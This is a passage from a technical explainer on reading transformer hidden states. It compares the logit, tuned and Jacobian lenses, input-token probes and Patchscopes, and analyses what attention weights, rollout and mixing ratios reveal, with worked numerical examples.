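During training the model stays frozen, and only the translators change. At each position, the lens produces a distribution from the hidden state at its layer. Gradient descent then adjusts A and b to reduce

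D(final output ‖ TunedLens(h)),

averaged over positions. The target is the model's own distribution rather than the true next word. If the model wrongly expects "Chicago" after "Barack Obama was born in", the lens should learn to return "Chicago" too. This removes the incentive for the lens to learn facts about the text that the model hasn't learned.

Each translator starts as the identity, so the tuned lens begins as the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues trained the translators for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens, or about 66 million tokens. They used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a learning rate that started at 1.0 and fell linearly, gradients clipped to a norm of 1, and a weight decay of 0.001. The text came from each model's own validation data where possible, and otherwise mostly from the validation data of the Pile, a public text collection. For GPT-Neo, they kept the model's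 last layer as part of the lens, as nostalgebraist had done, and lowered the starting learning rate to 0.25.

One could instead train a new unembedding matrix for every layer, but this requires far more parameters. For a model with the dimensions of gpt-oss-120b, A would contain 8.3 million numbers (2,880 × 2,880), while a new unembedding matrix would contain 579 million. Belrose and colleagues found that new unembedding matrices also took longer to train and often had worse perplexity afterward.

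The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth on GPT-NeoX-20B and all the Pythia models. It was much less biased than the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B, and its perplexity curves varied less between independently trained models. On BLOOM 560M, it lowered perplexity whether or not the lens included the model's last layer, so including that layer does not replace the learned correction.

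Belrose and colleagues then applied the translator from one layer to the hidden states of another. They define the *transfer penalty* as the increase in cross-entropy loss over the loss on the translator's own layer. In Pythia 12B, the penalty was low between neighbouring layers and grew with distance. Translators transferred better between layers with similar covariance (the rank correlation between transfer penalty and covariance similarity was −0.78). They transferred worse from layers with the two outlier dimensions to layers without them than in the other direction.

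This supports the idea that the layers gradually change their code, although covariance can't detect every change. If a model encodes its predictions along two directions with equal variance, rotating the encoding by 90 degrees in the plane they span leaves the covariance matrix unchanged, but the unembedding matrix would then decode every prediction incorrectly.

A lens trained on one model can also work on a closely related model. Vicuna 13B is a chat model fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA 13B. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on LLaMA, copied the translators to Vicuna and used Vicuna's own unembedding matrix. On general text, the divergence from Vicuna's final output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than with a lens trained on Vicuna. On a set of conversations, they found no significant difference. Fine-tuning for chat therefore seems to have left how the intermediate layers encode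 information largely unchanged.

### A model with four dimensions

A small example shows how a layer can look wrong to the logit lens, right to the tuned lens and contain a token that neither of them returns. Suppose that a hidden state has four numbers and, for simplicity, that there is no normalization. The first two encode the input token, with (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". The last two encode the prediction. The unembedding matrix ignores the first two numbers and compares the last two with one vector for each vocabulary item:

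| Vocabulary item | Vector in dimensions 3 and 4 |
|---|---|
| sat | (1, 0) |
| ran | (0, 1) |
| cat | (−1, 0) |
| dog | (0, −1) |

At some layer, the state above "cat" is (1, 0, 2, 0). The scores are 2 for "sat", 0 for "ran", −2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", so the softmax gives "sat" a probability of

e² / (e² + 1 + e⁻² + 1) = 7.39 / 9.52 ≈ 0.78.

"Cat" gets a probability of about 0.01, the lowest of the four, although the first two numbers encode it perfectly.

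The next layer rotates the prediction by 90 degrees, from (2, 0) to (0, 2), and a later layer rotates it back before the output. Between these two layers, the logit lens gives "ran" a probability of 0.78. This readout looks normal but is wrong, because the model's final prediction is still "sat". The tuned lens can learn the inverse rotation, which maps (0, 2) back to (2, 0), so that it matches the final output exactly.

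| State | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Probe for the input token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above "cat", before the turn: (1, 0, 2, 0) | sat | sat | cat |
| Above "cat", after the turn: (1, 0, 0, 2) | ran | sat | cat |
| Above "dog", after the turn: (0, 1, 0, 2) | ran | sat | dog |

The last two rows differ only in the first two dimensions, and each lens gives the same readout for both rows. A linear probe can identify the input token every time by checking which of the first two numbers is larger. The tuned lens doesn't learn to do this because undoing the rotation already brings its divergence from the final output to zero, and adding anything from the first two dimensions to the last two would make the match worse.

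Applying this layer's translator to the layer before the turn would rotate a correct prediction from (2, 0) to (0, −2), and the lens would return "dog". The probability of "sat" would fall from 0.78 to 0.11, a transfer penalty of 2 nats when "sat" is the true next word.

The tuned lens can also return a prediction that the model hasn't made yet. Suppose an early layer contains only the input token, so that the state is (1, 0, 0, 0) above "cat" and (0, 1, 0, 0) above "dog", and the model always ends up predicting "sat" after "cat" and "ran" after "dog". The best A then sends the code for "cat" to (2, 0) in the last two dimensions and the code for "dog" to (0, 2). The lens returns "sat" at a layer that contains only "cat", because it translates the input token, which is still fully intact, into the next token.

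### A lens directed at the input token

The tuned lens is the wrong tool for deciding whether a layer has lost its input token. It is trained to match the model's final output, so its failure to return the input token is no evidence of loss. On BLOOM and OPT, where the logit lens often returns the input token, the tuned lens's correction may even hide evidence that the token is still there, because matching the final output requires moving probability from the input token to the next one.

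Brunner and colleagues' linear map for BERT has nearly the same form as a translator, but it is trained to recover the input token rather than to match the model's final output. Both kinds of map can succeed on the same hidden state because each can use different directions, as they would in the four-dimensional model.

A proper test for a decoder would combine Brunner's target with the tuned lens's choice from the whole vocabulary. Let E be the model's embedding matrix, with one row for each token. An input-directed lens could take the form

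InputLens(h) = softmax(E · (C·h + c)),

where the matrix C and the vector c are specific to each layer. Training would leave the model and E unchanged and minimize −log P(input token), the surprise of the lens at the token that the model actually received. One would first apply E to the hidden state directly, without C and c. A token that this returns is still readable through the model's own embedding matrix. If the lens returns it only with the learned correction, the layer has kept the token in another form.

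Several controls would make the result easier to interpret:

- **Unseen words.** Because E already has a row for every token, the lens can score tokens that never occurred in its training text. Testing it on those would show whether it has learned a general translation or memorized individual words.
- **Context.** At "Obama", a lens could guess the input token from traces of "Barack". The model's own prediction at the previous position provides a baseline. If the model gave "Obama" a probability of 0.9 there and the lens gives it 0.95, the hidden state has added only 0.08 bits. If someone replaces "Obama" with "table", which the model expected with a probability of one in a million, and the lens gives "table" a probability of one half, the gain is about 19 bits.
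- **Neighbours.** Training the same kind of lens to recover tokens at nearby positions would show whether the token at the state's own position stands out, as it did in BERT.

In models with rotary position embeddings, E contains no position information, so this lens would also avoid the mixture of word and position that complicated the result on BERT.

If such a lens failed to recover the token, that would not prove the token is gone, because by the injectivity theorem some trace of it almost always remains. Recovering the token would also leave open whether later layers use it.

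Feucht and colleagues' linear probes come close to this design, since they predict the current token from the whole vocabulary. Their accuracy dropped only at the last token of a name or a longer word. So if the tuned lens did not show the input token, it would be wrong at most positions in those two Llama models to conclude that the layer had lost it.

### Matching the final hidden state instead of the output

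Yom Din and colleagues also trained linear maps to make early layers readable, but with a target that lies between the other two. For a pair of layers, they collected hidden states from 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, one random position in each, and used linear regression to find the matrix A that minimizes

Σ ‖A·h(l) − h(m)‖², summed over the sentences,

where m is the later layer. To decode layer l, they map it to the last layer and apply the unembedding matrix.

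Squared error counts every dimension, so this map has to reproduce the whole final vector, including directions that barely affect the unembedding matrix's output. If the last layer still contained the input token in such directions, preserving it would reduce the map's error but not the tuned lens's loss, which depends only on the resulting probabilities. Applying the unembedding matrix to the mapped vector hides this difference, because the readout shows only likely next tokens.

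In the 48-layer GPT-2, the map's top guess at the early layers matched the model's final top prediction 28% to 45% of the time. Up to layer 44, the map was more than 20 percentage points more accurate than decoding the hidden state unchanged. Nostalgebraist's original grid thus understated how much GPT-2's early layers reveal about the prediction, even though the logit lens works best on GPT-2.

The contrast was greater in a 24-layer BERT, where Yom Din and colleagues replaced a word with a mask token and tried to decode BERT's prediction for it. In the first ten layers, hidden states decoded without the map almost never gave a token that the model ranked highly. For "aldridge had shoulder surgery in" followed by a mask, layer 12 gave "cyclist" and "emergencies" without the map, and "2009" and "2008" with it. In 50 sentences that they checked by hand at every layer, 85.4% of the top five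 tokens fitted the context grammatically with the map and 52.8% without it.

All the BERT states in this experiment came from mask tokens, so the results can't show whether BERT preserves an ordinary input token. They do show that an unreadable layer can still contain the information needed for a prediction. The hidden states at most pairs of layers looked almost unrelated when compared directly, but applying a single matrix could recover a plausible prediction.

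### Using the model itself as the decoder

Another method, *Patchscopes*, replaces the learned map with the model's own layers. According to *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026), it decodes a vector by patching it into another prompt. The second prompt determines what kind of answer to expect.

A prompt that repeats words, such as "cat → cat; hello → hello; x →", is a natural choice for testing token identity. The model runs on this prompt with the hidden state at "x" replaced by the state under study, say the layer-20 state above "in". The examples make the model likely to repeat whatever the patched state encodes, so the next token serves as the readout. This requires no trained map, and the remaining layers can decode forms that a linear map cannot.

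The model's answer is harder to interpret. If the model responds with "in", the patched state still contains the input token in a form that later layers can copy. If it responds with "Hawaii", the prediction has a stronger effect on the output in this prompt, but the state may also contain "in". The layer at which one inserts the state also matters, because the layers above it are trained to process states encoded in a particular way. Like the trained lenses, a token-identity prompt therefore gives good evidence that the input token survives when it returns that token, but only weak evidence that the token is lost when it returns something else.

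### The Jacobian lens and words that are neither input nor output

Some information in the middle layers concerns neither the input token nor the next one. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) introduced the *Jacobian lens*, which is meant to find this information. It measures how a small change to a hidden state would affect the model's later output.

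A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. For a hidden state at position t and layer l, the matrix ∂h(L,t′)/∂h(l,t) describes how a small change there affects the last hidden state at position t′, which may be the same position or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens:

J(l) = average of ∂h(L,t′)/∂h(l,t), over all t, all t′ from t onwards and all prompts.

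The readout then takes the familiar form:

JacobianLens(h) = softmax(Norm[J(l)·h] · U).

Replacing J with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Unlike A in the tuned lens, J isn't fitted to the model's output at the current position. It captures the average effect, over many contexts, that a direction in the hidden state has on the model's output at the current and later positions. In the four-dimensional model, the lens that uses J could respond to the first two dimensions if later positions tended to repeat "cat", even if "cat" was never the next token.

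Most of the experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5, with layers numbered from 0 to 100 by relative depth. In one, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to copy a sentence about an old painting while evaluating 3² − 2 without writing out the calculation. They read the hidden states at the token "ook", a piece of "crookedly". The Jacobian lens returned "arithmetic" and "math" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". It returned "edly", the actual next token, only in the last few layers. For most of the network, the readouts at "ook" therefore concerned a calculation that appeared in neither the copied sentence nor the output.

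Some such cases occur without an explicit instruction. When the model read a list of unrelated words separated by commas, the top 25 readouts at each comma included about six of the words so far, counting a word if it appeared at any middle layer. At the comma after the single word "shark", the readouts included "whale", "fish" and "ocean", almost none of which had appeared in the list. A comma has little content of its own, and its column seems to hold a running summary of the text.

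Gurnee and colleagues divide the layers into three bands. Up to about layer 38, the readouts are mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, they often show words related to the topic or to an intermediate step. In the last few layers, they show the next token. The researchers set the boundaries largely from statistics of the lens itself, and acknowledge that the first band may look empty because the lens fails there.

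On a question that requires the model to work out "Mars" before answering "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only fragments below layer 58. The tuned lens returned "red" from layer 38 onwards and ranked "Mars" lower, if it appeared at all. Gurnee and colleagues chose this prompt to illustrate the difference, but they also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate words. The Jacobian lens recovered these words best on all six, and the tuned lens did worst overall. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on two sets where the next token at the tested position had little to do with the content.

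The tuned lens, however, matched the model's final output best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. The tuned lens is designed for this task, which makes it unsuitable for finding intermediate content. The six sets also favour the Jacobian lens somewhat because they contain only single-token intermediates.

To check that the model uses these intermediates, Gurnee and colleagues removed the component of the hidden state along one word's direction. On the multi-step questions, removing the direction given by the Jacobian lens changed the output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing the direction given by either of the other lenses.

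The comparison also showed that the tuned lens's entire advantage in the first third of the network came from the constant b. Its matrix A was close to the identity there, and without b its readouts were almost the same as those of the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens ignores the input at these depths. LogitLens(h + b) still depends on h, but if b is large enough, the readout will be nearly the same at every position and give high probability to tokens that are frequent everywhere. This makes it more likely that the frequent words Gupta and colleagues found in the early layers of four other models came from the lens and not from the models.

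Even the Jacobian lens accounts for only a small part of each hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues approximated hidden states in the middle layers as sums of about 25 of the lens's word directions, which explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained. The rest may include the input token, grammatical information and much else that doesn't match a single vocabulary item. "Blackmail", for instance, spans several tokens, so the lens can show only the fragment "black". A variant that averages hidden states from contexts leading up to the whole word did return "blackmail", though, like the tuned lens, it sometimes gave the answer early.

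*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) reports a similar limit in a transformer built from units that respond to recognizable features. A tuned lens made the computation behind a prediction visible several layers earlier than the logit lens did. Most of the feed-forward units responded selectively to their inputs, but only about half of them wrote something that decoded to a category of words. The others seemed to carry more abstract concepts. An unreadable state in the middle layers may therefore have no word that fits it, whichever lens one applies.

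### How much a lens readout omits

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple (2026) measured how much information survives when a tuned lens turns hidden states into scores. They used models that accept images, because an image contains many details that a question doesn't ask about. The researchers showed each model a scene of coloured shapes and asked whether it contained a particular object. They then tested whether linear probes could recover details of the scene from the hidden states, from tuned lens readouts across all layers, or from the model's final scores.

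For Qwen3-VL-8B, the results depended heavily on how many vocabulary items the readout included:

| What the probe received | Colour of the object (accuracy) | Location in the image (accuracy) | Number of other objects (average error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the best layer | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Tuned lens scores for all forms of "yes" and "no", every layer | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| Tuned lens scores for the top two answers, every layer | 0.62 | 0.21 | 1.13 |
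| Final scores for the top two answers | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.78 |
| Baseline | 0.12 | 0.11 | 2.00 |

With only two scores per layer, the probe lost much of the detail. When given the scores for all forms of "yes" and "no", about 10 to 13 tokens, it recovered the object's colour almost as well as from the hidden state, but it lost more of the background detail. Two other models showed similar patterns, as did tests on photographs.

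Much of the loss thus comes from looking at only a few scores. A grid that shows one top token per cell discards nearly all the information in the full set. The four-dimensional model is an extreme case because its unembedding matrix ignores two dimensions completely. A real unembedding matrix has far more columns than the hidden state has numbers, so it probably responds at least slightly to almost every direction. If the matrices involved discard no direction, the full set of scores determines the normalized vector, and a probe could in principle recover the input token from small differences between the scores.

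Fedzechkina and colleagues tested properties of images, however, not the identity of input tokens.

### Input tokens that the Jacobian lens misses

More direct evidence about unreadable input tokens comes from two experiments that altered the input or the hidden state. In one, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries:

(1 − α)·x(B) + α·x(A).

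They did this for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences, and at each layer measured where the resulting hidden state lay on a scale from 0 (the state for pure B) to 1 (the state for pure A). In the early layers, this position changed smoothly with α, so a half-and-half mixture stayed roughly half and half. From about layer 38, the state lay close to one country's state or the other's, and switched abruptly between them at some value of α.

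So even in the band where the Jacobian lens returns mostly noise, the hidden state still encoded which embedding it had received and in what proportion. The measure fixes the end points at 0 and 1 in every layer, so it doesn't show how large the difference between the two countries was. After layer 38, the state still distinguished the countries but no longer encoded the proportions. The three views of token identity don't describe this change in form well, because the original embedding had faded while the identity it conveyed had become more definite.

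Zahedi and colleagues show more plainly that a lens can miss a token that the model is using. They gave Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer decoder, five examples of a task followed by a new word. The tasks included naming a country's capital, finding a word's opposite and translating a word into French. The Jacobian lens ranked a country first or second at the country's own position from layer 1 onwards, but at layer 4 it ranked the words in the other two tasks only about 200th at their own positions.

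To test whether those words were gone, Zahedi and colleagues replaced the hidden state at the word's position with the state from the same prompt with a different word. The model then gave the answer for the new word in 80% of cases for opposites and 88% for translations, so the hidden state must have contained enough information about the word for later layers to find its opposite or translation. But when they ranked all vocabulary items by how much the replacement raised their lens scores at layer 12, the new word came only about 1,100th for opposites and 2,100th for translations.

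They attribute this to the averaging in the Jacobian lens. A country's name has much the same effect in most contexts, so averaging preserves it. A word like "flat", which has 24 senses in the dictionary database WordNet, has different effects in different contexts, and these partly cancel when averaged. Consistent with this, words with more senses tended to rank lower, with a correlation of 0.45 for opposites and 0.71 for translations. Other differences between the two kinds of words, such as grammatical category or frequency, might also contribute.

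Two of their examples show how late a token can become readable. At the position of "undue", the lens returned formatting tokens at layer 12 and "undue" at layer 18. At "comfortable", it returned formatting tokens up to layer 12, and the word entered the top five only at layer 23. By then, later positions had already taken over the information needed for the answer, so replacing the state at "comfortable" would no longer have changed the output.

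## Whether attention to a position is attention to its word

In the experiment on Gemma-3-4B-it, later positions had already received the information they used from the position of "comfortable" before the Jacobian lens returned that word there. The information must have moved through attention, the only step that carries information between positions. An attention map shows attention weights as lines between positions, with thicker lines for larger weights. These lines connect hidden states, so they connect words only if the states at both ends still represent their words. A thick line can also represent almost no effect, because a large weight on a vector close to zero contributes very little.

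### Queries, keys and values

An attention head uses three learned matrices to turn the hidden state at each position into three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value:

q(j) = h(j)·W_Q, k(j) = h(j)·W_K, v(j) = h(j)·W_V.

In BERT-Base, each of these has 64 numbers. The weight that position i gives to position j depends on how well the query at i matches the key at j:

a(i,j) = exp(q(i)·k(j)/√64) / Σ exp(q(i)·k(m)/√64), summed over all positions m that i can attend to.

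The head adds up the value vectors in these proportions, and a fourth matrix, W_O, turns the sum back into a vector of full length for the residual stream.

Suppose that in "Barack Obama was born in", a head at "in" gives "Obama" a weight of 0.8. In the first layer, the head can only obtain information about the token "Obama" and perhaps its position. At layer 20, the vector at that position may also contain information about "Barack", added by earlier heads, or a prediction of "was". The head doesn't copy the whole vector, because a value has far fewer numbers than a hidden state. The key and the value can also draw on different parts of the state. A head might select the "Obama" position because the key there marks a person's name, and then copy the person's birthplace. An attention map would show the same thick line from "in" to "Obama" in all these cases.

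Words that span several tokens are a likely case where attention to a position is not just attention to the token there. Probe results from Feucht and colleagues may indicate that the state at the last piece of "Hawaii", the token "i", comes to represent the whole word. If it does, a later head that attends to that position is attending to "Hawaii".

The position that does the attending can change in the same way. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a German-to-English translation system. At one position, the system receives the English word "a" and must produce the next word, "student". In the earlier layers, this position attends mainly to "ein" (German for "a"). In the later layers, it attends to "Schüler" ("student"). An attention map would label the row "a" in every layer, although the later attention concerns the next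 word.

### How much of a hidden state comes from its own word

Brunner and colleagues measured the mixing in BERT with *Hidden Token Attribution*, their method for computing the gradient shares c(i,j). The share c(j,j) is the contribution of the token at the state's own position.

| After BERT layer | Median contribution of the position's own token | Positions where another token contributes more |
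|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

An average text has 58 tokens, so an equal share would be 1.7%. Even at the last layer, the position's own token contributes about six times as much as an average token. Among the other tokens, the closest neighbours contribute most at every depth, while distant tokens become more important in the later layers.

A linear map could still recover 93% of the tokens at the last layer because recovery only requires a token to leave a distinguishable trace, however small its contribution. Suppose a position's own token adds (1, 0) or (0, 1) to the first two numbers of a state, and the context adds (9, 0) to the next two. The token's contribution is only a tenth of their combined length, but a matrix that drops the last two numbers recovers the token every time.

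BERT's states are unlikely to be so neatly divided, but the figures point to something similar. Another token was the largest contributor at 30% of positions, while the map failed at only 7%. The map therefore identified a token that was not the largest contributor at no fewer than 23% of positions, though some of these successes may be due to positional information rather than the word. In decoders, a hidden state almost surely determines the whole input. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes as open the related question of how the recoverable signal relates to the directions the model uses for prediction.

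### Different weights with the same output

Even if every state still represented its word, an attention map would be ambiguous for long texts. Brunner and colleagues prove this for a single head. Let T be the matrix whose rows are the tokens' value vectors multiplied by W_O. If a is the vector of attention weights at one position, the head's output there is a·T.

Take 128 tokens and a head dimension of 64. T has 128 rows, but since each row passed through a vector of 64 numbers, at most 64 rows are independent. There are therefore at least 128 − 64 = 64 independent directions n with n·T = 0. Adding any of them to the weights leaves the output unchanged:

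(a + n)·T = a·T.

The new weights must also sum to one, so the entries of n have to sum to zero. This condition leaves at least 63 directions. No weight may be negative either. The softmax makes all the original weights greater than zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore give exactly the same output.

Different attention weights can produce the same output. For example, a head with dimension 1 might attend to three tokens whose values are 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2, and the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 2. On an attention map, the middle token would have the thickest line in the first case and the thinnest in the second.

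In a decoder, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the proof applies from position 66 onwards if the head dimension is 64. Llama 3.1 8B divides 4,096 dimensions among 32 heads, so its head dimension is 128 and the proof applies from position 130 onwards.

To remove the ambiguity, Brunner and colleagues define *effective attention*, which is what remains of the weights after subtracting the part that has no effect on the output:

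a(effective) = a − (projection of a onto all n with n·T = 0).

In the example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). This effective attention still gives an output of 2, but it doesn't sum to one, and in other cases it can contain negative numbers. A token whose value vector is zero always gets zero effective attention, however large its attention weight.

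This matters for the separator token that BERT adds after each sentence. On average, raw attention to it peaks in the middle layers, but effective attention shows no such peak, so the heads' outputs hardly depend on most of that weight. The peak in raw attention to full stops and commas between layers 10 and 12 also disappears in effective attention. In one layer 4 head, the largest effective weight away from the diagonal linked the verb "make" with the pronoun "them" 48 positions away. Large weights on the special tokens had obscured this link in the raw map, though Brunner and colleagues caution against generalizing from a single case.

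The proof bears on an older dispute about whether attention explains a model's decisions. As Brunner and colleagues recount, Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that one could replace the attention weights in some recurrent models without changing the decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that such alternative weights are easy to find but perform worse on a simple diagnostic task. The proof strengthens Jain and Wallace's point for transformers, because two very different attention maps can have identical effects on everything the model computes afterwards. Large attention weights alone therefore can't establish which positions supplied the information.

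But this doesn't make the weights arbitrary. Someone could insert the alternative weights by hand, but the head itself might be unable to produce them. With the keys fixed, varying a query of 64 numbers cannot yield every possible set of 128 weights. Two sets of weights that give the same output can also give different outputs when the input changes. If the middle token's value rises from 2 to 4 in the example, the output becomes 3.2 with the first set and 2.4 with the second. Effective attention therefore discards information in the original weights about how the head would respond to a different word.

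Nor does the proof depend on mixing. It applies just as well in the first layer, where every vector still belongs to one token.

### Tracing attention back to the input tokens

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a way to correct for mixing. Their method, *attention rollout*, treats each hidden state as a blend of the states one layer below and follows these blends down to the input. To include the residual connection, they average each attention matrix W with the identity matrix I:

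A = 0.5·W + 0.5·I.

Multiplying the matrices A from successive layers then gives each input token's share of a later state.

Take the three tokens "Barack Obama was" and two layers. In layer 1, the attention weights at the three positions are (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). In layer 2, the weights at "was" are (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), so a map of that layer shows "was" attending mostly to "Obama". After averaging with the identity, the layer 1 rows become (1, 0, 0), (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), and the layer 2 row becomes (0.05, 0.4, 0.55). The rollout for "was" is therefore

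0.05·(1, 0, 0) + 0.4·(0.25, 0.75, 0) + 0.55·(0.1, 0.3, 0.6) = (0.205, 0.465, 0.33).

The share of "Obama" falls from 0.8 to 0.465. Averaging with the identity matrix halves the layer 2 weight on "Obama" to 0.4. A quarter of that belongs to "Barack", because the state above "Obama" already contained it, which leaves 0.3 for "Obama". The other 0.165 comes from the state above "was", which received some of "Obama" in layer 1.

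Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer encoder trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They estimated each word's importance by replacing it with an unknown-word token and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer. They then compared these scores with attention from the model's classification token. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. A variant called *attention flow*, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow, reached 0.70.

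In the first layer, raw attention had a correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.32 for rollout, but in layers 3 and 4 its correlation was slightly negative. This fits the idea that an attention map describes words well only while the states are still close to single tokens. Rollout's advantage was much smaller on a DistilBERT model that classifies film reviews, where no method had a correlation with input gradients above 0.14.

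Both experiments used encoders. In a decoder, rollout favours the first tokens, because more paths lead back to them. *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, a 2026 analysis of position bias, derives the effect for an untrained decoder, whose heads spread their attention almost evenly over the available positions. With three tokens, two layers and the same averaging, its formula attributes 0.32 of the last position to the first token, 0.24 to the second and 0.44 to the third. The first token gets a larger share than the second even though no head gives it more weight. To correct for this bias, Abnar and Zuidema recommend normalizing the attention weights by the number of positions each position can attend to before using rollout on a decoder.

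Rollout also treats all value vectors as equally important and ignores the effects of the MLP blocks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore interprets the result as describing propagation through attention, not how the hidden states change.

### Counting the vectors as well as the weights

The half that rollout assigns to the residual connection is an assumption, and measurements suggest that it is too low. In their 2020 paper, Kobayashi and colleagues began with the attention head alone. They wrote its output as a sum of terms a(i,j)·f(h(j)), where f applies the value and output matrices, and measured the length of each term:

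‖a(i,j) · f(h(j))‖.

In BERT-Base, the separator token often had a large attention weight but a short vector. Its weights and vector lengths had a rank correlation of −0.69 across all heads, so it generally contributed little to the output. This agrees with the result from effective attention, a different method. Common words such as "the" had shorter vectors than rare ones such as "Hawaii" but similar weights, so at equal weight they usually contribute less to a head's output.

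In a later paper, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), Kobayashi and colleagues extended the method to the whole attention block. They split its output into a part that comes from other positions and a part that comes from the position's own state, through the residual connection or through attention to itself. The *mixing ratio* compares the lengths of these two parts:

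r = ‖part from context‖ / (‖part from context‖ + ‖part from own state‖).

They computed several versions of the ratio to see what each component contributes.

| What the measure counts | BERT-Base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights and vector lengths | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, averaged with the identity as in rollout | 48.6% | 47.9% |
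| Vector lengths, with the actual residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, with layer normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

If we consider only the attention weights, almost all of the block's output seems to come from other positions. Comparing the actual vectors shows that less than a fifth does, mainly because the residual connection passes on a much longer vector than attention adds. This share tends to be higher in early layers. It is also higher for mask tokens in the middle and later layers, at 19–30% compared with 15–20% overall, as expected for positions with no word of their own to preserve.

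The result of the rollout example depends strongly on the weight given to the residual connection. A weight of 0.8 gives mixing per layer close to what Kobayashi and colleagues measured.

| Weight of the residual connection | Share of "Barack" | Share of "Obama" | Share of "was" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.205 | 0.465 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.69 |

The attention weights are identical in all three rows, yet a different word comes out on top in each.

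A mixing ratio of 18.8% can be consistent with an own-token contribution of 10.7% by gradients, because mixing accumulates across layers. The ratio covers only one block, and it counts the incoming state as the position's own even if that state is already mixed. If each of 12 blocks preserved 81.2% of what it received, the input token's share would fall to 0.812¹², or about 8%. This rough calculation ignores the MLP blocks and anything that returns from other positions.

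The two measures disagree for the first layer. The highest mixing ratio for any BERT token in any layer was 61.3%, which leaves 38.7% for the position's own state. The median share measured by gradients was already down to 30.6% after layer 1. One reason may be that Kobayashi and colleagues add the context vectors before measuring their length, so vectors in different directions partly cancel, while Hidden Token Attribution adds the lengths. For 57 perpendicular vectors of length 1, the length of the sum is about 7.5, while the sum of the lengths is 57.

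Kobayashi and colleagues also object that a gradient does not account for the size of the input vector. In the linear function 2·x(1) + x(2), for example, the gradient assigns two thirds of the attribution to x(1) even when x(1) is almost zero. But their own method omits the MLP blocks, and they tested it only on encoders.

### From attention to the predicted word

One can test the assumption that positions keep their words by building one explanation that relies on it and another that does not. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) does this for decoders. Because each block adds its output to the residual stream, a predicted word's score is the sum of each block's contribution, apart from the final normalization. One can further divide an attention block's contribution among the positions it attends to.

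Their *Logit* method assumes that each position keeps its token, and credits that token with everything its position contributes. *ALTI-Logit* first estimates how much of each input token every hidden state contains, by multiplying contribution matrices across layers much as rollout does. These matrices use the actual vectors and not just the attention weights. The contribution of input token s is then

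Σ Δ(l,j) · m(l,j,s), summed over layers l and positions j,

where Δ(l,j) is what the state at position j adds to the score through attention in layer l, and m(l,j,s) is the share of token s in that state.

In one example from the ALTI-Logit paper, two hidden states add 10 and 4 points to the score of "time". The token "upon" makes up half of the first state and a quarter of the second, so ALTI-Logit assigns it 10·½ + 4·¼ = 6 points. If the first state is at the position of "upon", the Logit method would assign the token all 10 of that state's points.

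Ferrando and colleagues compared the methods on sentences in which grammar determines the important word. In "A report about the Impressionists has", the word "report" requires "has" instead of "have", so a good explanation should rank it highly. On GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM models, both methods ranked the important words higher than explanations based on gradients or on deleting words did. The two methods generally performed similarly, but ALTI-Logit did better when the important word was far from the prediction, especially in subject-verb agreement.

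For these short sentences, treating a position as its word therefore often gives a reasonable explanation, even though the states are mixed. But the test only checks whether the right word ranks highly, and it assumes that the model relies on the grammatically relevant word. ALTI-Logit also traces only the attention blocks' contributions back to input tokens and does not split the MLP blocks' contributions among them.

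### Attention sinks

In current decoders, the largest attention weights often go to a token with no content, called an *attention sink*. Many models begin each text with a special start token. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that Llama 3.1 405B gives this token almost 80% of all attention in a typical prompt. They also found that 46% of heads in the 8B model of the same family gave the start token an average weight of at least 0.8, compared with 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

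This attention can't provide information about the text. The start token has no earlier positions to attend to, so its hidden states are the same in every prompt, and attention to it can only add a multiple of a fixed vector. That vector also tends to be short. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, explains the consequence with the triangle inequality:

‖Σ a(i,j)·v(j)‖ ≤ Σ a(i,j)·‖v(j)‖.

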